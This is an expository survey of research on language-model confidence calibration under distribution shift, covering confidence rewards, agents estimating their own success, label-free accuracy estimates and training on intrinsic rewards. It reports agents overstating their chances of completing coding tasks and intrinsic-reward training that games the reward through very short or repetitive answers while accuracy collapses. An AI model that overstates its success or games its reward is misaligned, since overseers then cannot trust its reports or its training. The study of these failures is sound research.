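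| Test questions | Ordinary fine-tuning on the same set | Ordinary fine-tuning on ARC-Easy | EUA-Cal on the same set | EUA-Cal on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| SciQ | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.172 | 0.183 | 0.036 | 0.093 |

The figures are expected calibration errors (ECEs). With EUA-Cal, the shift matters on ARC-Challenge, where training on ARC-Easy gives more than twice the error of training on ARC-Challenge itself. Shift can do little further damage to the calibration of a model that is already badly calibrated everywhere. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on ARC-Easy, EUA-Cal still roughly halved the error on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, so some of the benefit carried over.

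### Why further training can make a model overconfident

Ordinary fine-tuning treats the listed answer to each question as 100% correct. After repeated passes over the same questions, a model can assign nearly 100% probability to every listed answer and be right each time. It is then calibrated on the questions it has memorised but overconfident on others.

Base models are often better calibrated than the post-trained models that developers make from them, at least when confidence means the probability of an answer's tokens. The training signals suggest a reason. In pretraining, the penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that after a certain kind of passage the next word is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and nothing in the passage helps to tell which. The average penalty for giving "yes" a probability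 of p is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.7. Pretraining therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the actual frequencies. The corpus is also so large that a model has less opportunity to memorise each passage than it does with a small fine-tuning set. These are still frequencies of words in text, so they match the frequencies of right answers only where people usually follow such questions with the truth.

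Now suppose developers train the same model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "yes" is right 70% of the time. Always answering "yes" earns 0.7 on average, while answering "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time earns 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of answering "yes" towards 100%, although "yes" is still right only 70% of the time. If the model also states its confidence in words, the reward does not depend on that statement, so it does not keep the stated confidence accurate. Training on people's ratings could have a similar effect if raters prefer answers that sound sure.

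Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, measured how rewarding only correct answers affects a model's stated confidence. They trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers, then tested them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The smaller model's accuracy on GPQA rose from 36% to 39%, but its ECE rose from 0.42 to 0.61 and its AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.50. A model that claimed near-certainty about every answer would get almost exactly these results. It would be wrong 61% of the time, so its ECE and Brier score would both be about 0.61. The measured Brier score was also 0.61.

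This comparison isolates the effect of rewarding only correctness. It does not directly compare base and post-trained models, because the starting model had already had some further training to state its confidence in a fixed format.

### Rewards that score confidence

Developers can change this by rewarding accurate confidence as well as right answers. Let p be the model's stated confidence, and let c be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The extra reward is 1 − (p − c)², which is 1 minus the answer's Brier score. The model does best on average by stating the actual probability that its answer is right. The reward for correctness is still needed, because without it the model could earn the maximum reward by giving wrong answers with 0% confidence.

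Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, trains a model to state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates how likely it is to solve the problem, and the reward compares this estimate with its success rate over several attempts at the same problem. After answering, the model estimates how likely that answer is to be right, and the reward compares this second estimate with whether the answer is right. All the training used maths problems with known answers. The researchers then scored the second estimate on new maths problems, on GPQA, and on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

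| Test questions | 7B: accuracy | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 30B: accuracy | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New maths problems | 78% | 0.028 | 0.81 | 82% | 0.022 | 0.80 |
| GPQA | 38% | 0.093 | 0.59 | 58% | 0.025 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.082 | 0.81 | 57% | 0.111 | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.296 | 0.67 | 5% | 0.399 | 0.67 |

Much of what the models learned on maths carried over. The larger model was nearly as well calibrated on GPQA as on maths, whereas the same model trained with a correctness-only reward had an ECE of 0.40 on GPQA. Both models got almost every SimpleQA question wrong, and their confidence fell, but not nearly enough. Adding accuracy and ECE again gives an average confidence of about 35% for the smaller model and 45% for the larger one, when 5% would have been right.

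The smaller model's result on GPQA is nearly the reverse of the video probe's. Its confidence dropped to roughly the right level for such questions, but its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.59, so its confidence only weakly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. A shift can damage either calibration or discrimination and leave the other mostly intact.

Calibration on familiar questions was also a poor predictor of which method would stay calibrated on unfamiliar ones. The researchers trained another version of the smaller model with the two comparisons swapped, so the reward scored the first figure against a single attempt and the second against the group. Its ECE on maths was 0.024, slightly better than CALIBER's, but on SimpleQA it was 0.529, compared with CALIBER's 0.296. A simpler method, which asked for confidence only before the reasoning, gave the larger model an ECE of 0.023 on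 maths but 0.756 on SimpleQA. Its AUROC on maths was 0.51. The model seems to have stated about 80% confidence for nearly everything, which kept its ECE low on maths, where it was 83% accurate.

Finlay and colleagues used the maths test questions to choose which stage of training to keep for each method, which makes the maths results look somewhat better than they should. Part of the apparent loss under shift may come from that choice.

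### The shifts that an experimenter can choose

Calibration can't be measured without labels, so these experiments can only study shifts for which labeled test sets exist. People write benchmark questions about subjects they understand well enough to grade the answers, and they have probably written a lot about those subjects elsewhere, where a model could learn from it. A proposal to restock a reef by an untried method has no such literature, so averaging the ECE over many benchmarks would not estimate the ECE on proposals like it.

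Some experiments use artificial shift. Xie and colleagues tested image classifiers on standard sets of pictures to which other researchers had added increasing amounts of noise, blur and other damage, so researchers can track ECE as the damage gets worse. But they know the right answers for the damaged pictures only because the damage doesn't change the correct label, so a blurred picture of a frog is still labelled "frog". The method therefore produces only covariate shift and leaves out concept shift, which is more dangerous.

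The results also depend heavily on which labelled set someone picks. If Finlay and colleagues had tested their larger model only on GPQA, they would have found that its calibration barely changed from maths, but if they had used only SimpleQA, it would have seemed to collapse. The charity would need some reason, beyond these scores, to think that its proposal resembled one set more than the other.

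### Agents predicting their own success

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor. People would like to know how likely an agent is to succeed before they give it a long task or accept its result. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult changes to existing software that uses automated tests to determine success. Each attempt ran for up to about fifteen minutes. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began and again after inspecting the finished code, but it could not run the tests. The three models studied were leading systems from late 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

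| Model | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | Actual success | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

GPT-5.2-Codex succeeds on 35% of tasks. Predicting a 35% chance of success for every task would give a Brier score of 0.23. The estimates the agent made after seeing the code were worse, with a score of 0.40.

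Inspecting the finished work did not improve the ranking for any of the three models. The small drops in AUROC could be due to chance, since the sample is small and the confidence intervals are wide, but one case, in which the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, suggests how a drop might happen. Before the work began, the estimated chance of success was 45%, and the agent said the main risk was having to know the exact name of an internal setting without being able to look it up. The estimate rose to 82% after the agent produced plausible-looking code, but the code failed. Kahneman and Klein described the same weakness in people, whose confidence often reflects how well the information they have fits together.

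Kaddour and colleagues got lower estimates by telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, but the estimates dropped by about the same amount for successful and failed attempts, so the instruction had only made the agent more pessimistic overall. For the other two models, the estimates dropped more on failures, although with so few tasks this could be chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, fitting a curve from the original estimates to the known outcomes reduced the ECE much further, to 0.01. Such a curve can correct the general level of confidence, but an increasing curve keeps the tasks in the same order, so it doesn't improve the weak AUROC.

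In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested on 1,140 short programming tasks was overconfident, although most models ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. On longer software tasks, they asked ten models for a new confidence estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

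Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite drift in Claude Opus 4.5, whose average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. Their prompt asked the agent to consider signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt, and the models also differed. The growing doubt did little to distinguish failures from successes, because confidence fell by an average of 46 percentage points in successful attempts and 38 in failed ones.

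Barkan and colleagues also tested whether feedback helps. They offered each model a series of nine programming contracts, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure, and told it the result of each contract it took. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose, although its AUROC did not improve. Its confidence was already somewhat informative about which tasks it could do, and a few failures made it more selective. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many contracts it accepted and made almost no profit. Even the models that learned most from their failures still predicted success more than half of the time.

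Fitting a curve to past outcomes and reporting the result of each contract both depend on tests that show whether code works. An agent that designs a reef restoration would produce no comparable test results for years.

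## Experiments on checking and correcting confidence without labels

Labels from eight new videos were enough to correct the video probe's threshold, but the charity has no labels for its proposal or any like it. Several methods estimate a model's accuracy on new inputs, or correct its confidence on them, without labels for those inputs. The same unlabeled data could occur whether the model is always right or always wrong, so each method needs an assumption that cannot be confirmed from the data.

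### Counting the confident answers

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed alongside their impossibility result, estimates a model's accuracy over a batch of new inputs. It sets a confidence threshold using held-out source examples with labels. If a model is right about 90 of 100 old reefs, the threshold is a value that 10 of its 100 confidence scores fall below, say 0.7. If 35% of its scores on the new proposals are below 0.7, ATC estimates that its accuracy on them is 65%.

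The ten old reefs below the threshold may include some that the model got right. The estimate is exact whenever there are as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it, because they cancel out. ATC sets the threshold so that the two numbers are equal on the old data, and relies on them staying equal on the new data. The model doesn't have to be calibrated on either dataset.

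Garg and colleagues prove that the assumption holds in a toy problem where a model relies partly on a real cue and partly on a shortcut. For the reefs, the shortcut might be whether a site lies in a marine reserve. When the shortcut points to the right answer, the model is right and confident. Suppose that when it points to the wrong answer, the model is wrong half the time and half of its scores fall below the threshold. If the shortcut is wrong on 10% of the old reefs, 5% of all answers are wrong and 5% of all scores are low. If it is wrong on 40% of the new reefs, both figures rise to 20%, so the estimate is still right. But if the real cue also becomes weaker, errors can increase faster than low scores, so ATC overestimates accuracy.

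On standard image and text benchmarks, ATC's estimates of accuracy had an average error mostly below 6 percentage points. For newly collected photographs in the same categories as ImageNet, a large image collection, the error was 0.8 points, while using the model's average confidence as the estimate gave an error of 6 points. ATC's errors were larger when a familiar category contained unfamiliar members, such as dog breeds that were not in the training data. In one set of animal categories the average error rose from 4 points to 11, and in one set of objects from 10 to 18. A coral bred for warmer water would also be an unfamiliar member of a familiar category.

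ATC has done less well on language models. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested it on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, fine-tuned to answer questions by marking a span in a passage. ATC's estimates were off by an average of 24% of the true score when the passages changed from encyclopedia articles to Amazon reviews, but by only 4% when they changed to newspaper articles.

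More recent work tests a related use of thresholds, accepting a language model's answer only if its confidence is high enough. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), the model's accuracy fell from 81% on familiar datasets to 65% on six others. The confidence scores still ranked answers better than competing methods did, but the same threshold let through a larger share of wrong answers. ATC's accuracy estimate could still be correct if there were as many extra right answers below the threshold, but checking this would require labels.

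A threshold can also become too strict on new data. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set thresholds on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro to control the error rate among accepted answers. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, those thresholds rejected every answer from the Qwen and Gemma models. Thresholds carried over from one set of open-ended factual questions to another also rejected every answer. This second result is weak evidence about transfer, because thresholds that used labels from the new set rejected every answer too.

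### Agreement between models

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimate accuracy by comparing models with one another. They build on an earlier finding about benchmarks that come in an old and a new version. If one plots many models by their accuracy on each version, the points often lie close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b.

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. With a = 0.8 and b = −0.3, a model with 90% accuracy on the old data should have about 77% on the new data. But finding a and b from accuracies requires labels for the new data.

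Agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, can be measured without labels. Baek and colleagues found that when models' accuracies on old and new inputs lie on a line, the agreements between pairs of neural networks lie on nearly the same line. One can therefore measure how often each pair agrees on the old inputs and on the new ones, fit a and b to those figures, and put each model's old accuracy into the equation to estimate its new accuracy. A refined version also uses how often each model agrees with the others on the new inputs.

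On eight image shifts where the agreements lay close to a line, the refined estimates were off by at most 4 percentage points on average, and by about 2 or less on seven of the eight. The method also has a partial check, because widely scattered agreements suggest that the estimate may be wrong. The agreements were widely scattered for photographs from wildlife cameras and for images of cancer tissue, where the average error was about 5 points. ATC was off by about 12 points on both, with no comparable warning.

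The method assumes that the two lines coincide. They do not for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, and Baek and colleagues do not explain why they do for neural networks. Models that learned the same shortcut can also agree on wrong answers. According to *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), the method would systematically overestimate accuracy if applied naively to data with such shortcuts.

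Shared mistakes are more likely with language models, because developers often fine-tune many versions of one pretrained model. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* compared ways of making these versions differ. Versions trained on the examples in different orders, or on different samples of them, agreed too much on new inputs, so the fitted line underestimated the drop in accuracy. Starting each version with a different random final layer worked much better. On the shift to Amazon reviews, the average error with this method was 6% of the true score, compared with 10% for different orders and 16% for different samples. Combining several pretrained models and random final layers reduced the error to between 4% and 5%.

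However, the method did not reliably predict the accuracy of pretrained models that answered without any fine-tuning, which is how most people now use language models. *Operadic consistency* (2026) estimates accuracy without fine-tuning, by measuring how consistent a model's outputs are on a set of questions and fitting a line from consistency to accuracy. A line fitted to eleven models predicted the accuracy of a twelfth to within about 3 percentage points on average. This method still needs labels, because someone has to grade the eleven models' answers to the same questions.

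### Agreement among a model's own answers

An accuracy estimate for a whole batch doesn't give the charity a confidence level for its one proposal. The charity could train a separate estimator on graded questions and apply it to the proposal, but such estimators often transfer badly. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) found that they learn which kinds of questions are easy, and that this knowledge becomes unreliable when the questions change. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which requires no training, did at least as well as the trained estimators on familiar questions and substantially better on questions unlike those used in training.

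*Circe* (2026) reports a similar pattern for classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Two classifiers trained on labelled answers had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.58 on four benchmarks. Three measures that used no labels were more consistent, exceeding 0.55 on every benchmark, though 0.55 is only slightly better than chance (0.5).

A common label-free measure of confidence is self-consistency, the probability that two answers from the same model to the same question match. Estimating it for one question can take dozens of answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) uses only two answers per question by pooling results across questions. Suppose that on 100 ungraded questions the model's tokens have an average probability of about 0.9, and its second answer matches its first on 70 of them. The method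 then assigns 70% confidence to answers with that average token probability. It fits this correction over the whole range of average token probabilities, requiring only that confidence never falls as the probability rises. After that, the model answers each new question once.

Another version starts from the model's internal activations instead of token probabilities. It trains a small classifier on them to predict whether two answers will match, then corrects the classifier's scores in the same way on separate questions.

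With enough questions from the same distribution, the corrected confidence c is guaranteed to approach the average self-consistency S of the answers that receive it. Whether it also matches correctness is a different matter, as this inequality makes clear:

|P(right | c) − c| ≤ |E[S | c] − c| + |P(right | c) − E[S | c]|.

Adding ungraded questions shrinks the first term on the right-hand side. The second term is the gap between how often the model agrees with itself and how often it is correct, which ungraded questions cannot measure, however many there are.

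Across nine reasoning models and five datasets, the version with the learned score had an average ECE of 0.083 when fitted and tested on questions from the same dataset. The raw token probabilities had an ECE of 0.197, and the same procedure with correctness labels had 0.051. Zollo and colleagues then fitted the corrections on some languages and tested them on others, and did the same with different sets of maths problems and factual questions. The guarantee does not apply under these shifts. The table gives the average ECE.

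| Source of confidence | New languages | New maths set | New factual set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Corrected token probabilities | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Corrected learned score | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 answers to each new question | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

The learned score had the lowest error of the methods that need only one answer per new question, though only by a small margin on maths. Corrected token probabilities did worse than uncorrected ones on a new maths set, presumably because a given token probability corresponded to a different rate of agreement there.

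The method in the last row involves no transfer, because it measures agreement separately for each new question. Its error on factual questions was still 0.141, about the same as when the test questions came from a familiar dataset. Most of that error must therefore come from the difference between agreement and correctness, since a model that has learned a false fact can repeat it consistently.

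Zollo and colleagues fitted their corrections without correctness labels and kept the same settings for every model and dataset. Showing that agreement tracked correctness for these models on these questions still required an answer key. If the charity's model output "healthy" in a hundred separate attempts, it would be perfectly self-consistent whether or not the reef survived.

### Asking the model to grade its answer

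*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) presents SECL, a method in which a model answers a question and states its confidence. An unmodified copy of the model then judges whether the answer is correct, and the probability it gives to "True" serves as a second estimate of confidence. Because models tend to rate any answer they see as correct, SECL also gets this probability for several alternative answers and converts the results into a relative score.

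The two estimates often differ, and SECL trains the model to move its stated confidence towards the relative score. If the stated confidence is 90% and the score is 30%, SECL caps the 60-point difference at 15 points and subtracts half of that from the stated confidence, giving a training target of 82.5%. This training leaves the model's answers almost unchanged, unlike methods that reward a model for giving the answer it gives most often. When a monitor detects a change in how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, SECL goes through the next 50 questions and trains on those where the two estimates differ enough.

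Hedna and colleagues tested four small models on 2,000 questions as the topic shifted from maths to general knowledge, science and common misconceptions. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 56% to 78%.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, subjects reversed | AUROC before | AUROC after | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.241 |
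| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.189 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.222 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.149 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.254 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.173 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.251 |

These gains in calibration did little to help users tell which answers to trust. The AUROC fell for three of the four models, and Gemma and Phi ended with slightly worse Brier scores than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would give. The relative score that SECL trains on had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.72, so training failed to pass on much of its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The calibration gains also depended on the order of the subjects. For Llama 3.1-8B, reversing that order reduced the improvement in ECE from 63% to 16%.

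The training uses no labels, but labels influenced several choices made before it. Hedna and colleagues picked these four models because the relative score was better calibrated than the models' stated confidence, and they could only know this from graded answers. For another model, Qwen 2.5-3B, the score was worse at every setting they tried, and SECL brought no improvement. They also chose settings such as the 50-question burst by comparing results. A burst of 20 questions gave Llama 3.2-3B an ECE of 0.114, more than twice the 0.050 in the table.

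Hedna and colleagues also replaced the relative score with agreement among ten answers, keeping everything else the same. The ECE of Llama 3.2-3B rose to 0.432, compared with 0.170 before any training. The apparent conflict with Zollo and colleagues' results may be due to differences in the models and questions. Zollo and colleagues tested reasoning models, mostly larger ones, and a quarter of Hedna and colleagues' questions were about common misconceptions, on which a model may well give the same wrong answer every time. A signal that improves confidence estimates in one setting can therefore make them much worse in another, and no one could tell which had happened from the model's outputs alone.

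### A calibrated weaker model as a reference

Base models are often better calibrated than their post-trained versions, though less accurate. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the weaker base model as a reference for correcting the stronger post-trained one. The method requires both models' forecasts for the same unlabeled cases and assumes that the reference is calibrated.

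Two models are mutually calibrated if some possible set of outcomes would make both of them calibrated at once. Kong and colleagues prove that a correction guaranteed to improve the stronger model exists if and only if the two models are not mutually calibrated. Such a correction lowers the stronger model's expected Brier score under every possible truth that leaves the reference model calibrated. The theorem also covers many other scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. If the models are mutually calibrated, the stronger model's forecasts might already be the true rates, and any change would then make them worse.

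In their example, the stronger model forecasts whether investments will double in value. It gives a 10% chance to half of them, group A, and a 70% chance to the other half, group B. The reference gives every investment a 50% chance. If the reference is calibrated, half of all the investments double, but the stronger model's forecasts average only 40%, so the two cannot both be calibrated. A third party could make money on average, whatever happened, by offering each model bets that look profitable by its own forecasts.

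Let a and b be the true rates in groups A and B. A calibrated reference requires (a + b)/2 = 0.5, or a + b = 1. The correction moves the stronger model's pair of forecasts, (0.1, 0.7), to the nearest pair that adds up to 1. That means adding 0.1 to each, which gives 20% for group A and 80% for group B. The correction changes only the part of the expected Brier score that is the squared gap between forecast and true rate, so the average improvement is

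½[(0.1 − a)² − (0.2 − a)² + (0.7 − b)² − (0.8 − b)²] = 0.1(a + b) − 0.09.

Since a + b = 1, the correction lowers the Brier score by 0.01 whatever the individual rates are. If the true rates are 20% and 80%, the corrected forecasts equal those rates, and the score falls from 0.17 to 0.16.

But the true rates could also be 80% in group A and 20% in group B. The reference would still be calibrated and the guarantee would still hold, but the score would only fall from 0.53 to 0.52, while forecasting 50% for every investment would score 0.25. An investor who followed the corrected forecasts would choose group B, where only one investment in five doubles. The reference only fixes the average, so it can't be used to detect that the stronger model has the two groups reversed.

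The formula also shows how much harm a bad reference can do. If the stronger model's 10% and 70% were already right, a + b would be 0.8, and the correction would worsen the Brier score by 0.01. In this example, the correction helps only if more than 45% of the investments double. Kong and colleagues prove more generally that the correction is guaranteed to help only when its gain exceeds a penalty for the reference's calibration error.

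They tested the method on three families of models with about 8 billion parameters, using each base model as the reference for its post-trained version. The method reduced the post-trained models' ECE by more than 40% on common multiple-choice benchmarks and left their accuracy almost unchanged. The table gives the ECE on MMLU-Redux, a set of general knowledge questions, with temperature scaling on labelled questions for comparison.

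| Model family | Post-trained model | Base model | After correction | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.127 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.253 | 0.021 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.045 |

LLaMA's correction was the weakest, although its base model was the best calibrated of the three. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the base model having low confidence unusually often. A reference can be calibrated and still carry little information, like the one that assigns 50% to everything.

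The researchers learned each correction from ungraded questions in the benchmark they tested it on, so these results don't show how well a correction transfers to a new subject. Someone with enough ungraded questions in the new subject could fit a new correction, but it would work only if the base model were calibrated on that subject too. Zollo and colleagues found that base models' confidence was poorly calibrated in their tests of reasoning models.

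### Whether the replacement holds up on new inputs

Each of these methods replaces the missing labels with an assumption or a second model, which must also be reliable on the new inputs. Success on earlier distribution shifts is some evidence that it will be. Baek and colleagues, for instance, examined more than 20 benchmarks, but all such benchmarks leave out cases that nobody can grade yet.

Labelling a few of the new inputs would allow a more direct test. Kong and colleagues suggest using a small labelled set to choose a reference when nothing else is known about the models, but anyone with such a set could also use it to check the stronger model.

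Without labels, the charity would probably use a base model as the reference for correcting its current assistant. The two models learned from much the same text, so both may repeat errors in that text. If published accounts overstate the success of restocking, the base model's forecasts could be too high on average. Moving a more cautious assistant's forecasts towards the base model's would then raise them and make them worse.

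## Experiments on training a model on its own agreement and confidence

SECL adjusted a model's stated confidence and left its answers almost unchanged. Other researchers use similar signals to change the answers. They give a model questions without an answer key, score each attempt by the model's confidence or by agreement with its other attempts, and train it to produce more attempts like the high-scoring ones. This kind of score is called an intrinsic reward. If this training worked reliably, developers could improve models in fields where nobody can mark the answers, and the charity could train its model on the proposals it has to judge.

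### Two kinds of intrinsic reward

The training method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, and training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. When every attempt earns the same reward, the question does not change the model.

Certainty rewards depend on the probabilities that the model gives to tokens as it writes. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a measure called self-certainty:

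r = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ).

Here T is the number of tokens in the attempt, pₜ is the model's probability distribution for the token at position t, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, so the reward is zero if the model's distributions match U and grows as its probabilities become more uneven. Other certainty rewards are higher when entropy is lower, meaning that the model spreads its probability over fewer tokens.

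Agreement rewards compare the final answers of several attempts. The usual one is majority vote:

r = 1 if the attempt gives the group's commonest answer, and 0 otherwise.

If five of a model's eight attempts at a maths problem end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9, the five that end in 12 each receive a reward of 1. Researchers call the most common answer the majority even when it has less than half the votes. Internal coherence maximization, by contrast, is based on consistency across different questions.

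### Early gains

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on test questions without their answers. For each question, they sampled 64 attempts and rewarded those that matched the most common answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

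This method can train a model to be more accurate than its original majority vote, even though that vote supplies the first labels. On MATH-500, the majority vote was right 66.4% of the time before training, and single answers were right much more often than that afterwards. The model votes again at every step, so its labels can improve as it does.

Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, rewards only self-certainty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small base model, on 7,500 maths problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% when they rewarded correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, which tests programming, its accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while that of the model trained on correct answers fell to 8.5%. They hope that intrinsic rewards will eventually help train models whose work people can no longer evaluate.

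Some of these gains came from learning to produce usable answers. A smaller model in the same study often produced gibberish before Intuitor training, which raised its score on school maths problems from 0.2% to 71%. Presumably it could already do much of the arithmetic. Qwen models also improve when researchers reward them for things unrelated to correctness, so a gain on a Qwen model is weak evidence that its confidence is a good guide to the truth.

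### The sharpening theorem

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what repeated majority voting does to a model's answers to one question. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) In their analysis, each round of training balances earning rewards against a penalty for moving away from the model that started the round. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If a round continues until no further change would help, it multiplies the probability of every rewarded attempt by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Let p be the probability of the commonest answer. Its odds, p/(1 − p), then change by a fixed factor:

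new odds = e^(1/β) × old odds.

With β = 1, the factor is about 2.72. An answer with a 40% share has odds of 0.67. Over three full rounds, its odds rise to 1.81, then 4.93, then 13.4, which correspond to shares of 64%, 83% and 93%. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. If this most common answer is wrong and the right one starts with a 30% share, the right one falls to about 3.5%.

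By the theorem, the share of the initial majority answer approaches 100% if the same answer wins every vote and every round makes some minimum progress. The first condition can fail when two answers are nearly tied and the group is small. Real training also takes only a small step in each round, so the share moves only part of the way towards the figures above. To check the conditions, He and colleagues trained a model on four maths problems, one at a time, with 1,024 attempts per step. The same answer won throughout, and its share grew from 7–15% at the first step to more than 98% at the fiftieth. They give a full proof only for majority vote. They sketch an argument for other rewards, but it does not cover self-certainty.

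The growth compounds because the penalty in each round is measured from the model the previous round produced. If it were always measured from the original model, the share in the example would settle at 64%. A weak penalty would still allow near-certainty, though. He and colleagues used no penalty in their default runs. When they tried one with β = 0.005, for which the factor is e²⁰⁰, training still failed, only about 40 steps later than without it.

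Sharpening also makes its own training signal less informative. Zollo and colleagues could use agreement among a model's answers to measure confidence because it varied from question to question. After enough majority-vote training, the model agrees with itself on nearly everything, including its mistakes.

### Collapse

The main experiments by He and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a base model with 1.7 billion parameters, and about 17,000 maths problems. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training on correct answers, as measured on three sets of competition problems. Later, the average reward kept rising while accuracy fell, a pattern researchers call collapse.

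They tried to prevent the collapse by varying four settings for each of five intrinsic rewards. Nearly every version eventually got worse, and even with the most stable combination of settings, majority vote collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. Taking more votes brought the collapse on sooner. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts per problem and within 220 with 16, but stayed stable for a full pass with eight or fewer. A larger group gives a more reliable estimate of the model's most common answer, which also speeds up the sharpening.

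The five rewards failed in different ways. Performance declined gradually with majority vote and self-certainty. A reward equal to the probability of the whole attempt led to very short answers, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Ten tokens at 90% each have a joint probability of 35%, and a hundred have 0.003%. The two entropy rewards average over tokens, which removes the advantage of short answers but favors repetition. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model can predict the next repetition with near-certainty, so repeating it raises the average reward.

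He and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but self-certainty is a partial exception in their own results. It stayed stable for every number of attempts they tried, though it brought little improvement. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports the reverse for a maths-specialised model on maths problems, where majority vote stayed stable and self-certainty collapsed after about 200 steps. For a general model of the same size on science questions, both collapsed.

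The average majority-vote reward rises during both the improvement and the decline, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop training before the collapse. He et al. define the point of collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the intrinsic rewards match those that an answer key would give. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training on correct answers. He et al. recommend the measure as a way to choose models that takes little compute and no labels, but finding the collapse point as they define it requires an answer key.

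### Wrong answers that still help

He and colleagues trained the 1.7B model separately on each of 25 maths problems, using an entropy reward, to see whether training corrects errors or only entrenches them. In 22 cases, the model's top answer stayed right or wrong while its confidence grew. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The result depended mainly on whether the attempt with the highest reward was usually correct.

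The researchers then picked six problems on which the highest-reward attempt was mostly wrong and trained the model on each one separately. Its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. These were the two problems that the model had corrected when it trained on them directly. Its most confident attempts at them were already usually right, so a general increase in sharpness could have been enough to correct its answers. But a broader test gave a similar result. The researchers chose 32 problems for which the model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. Training on these wrong answers still improved the model's scores on two sets of competition problems.

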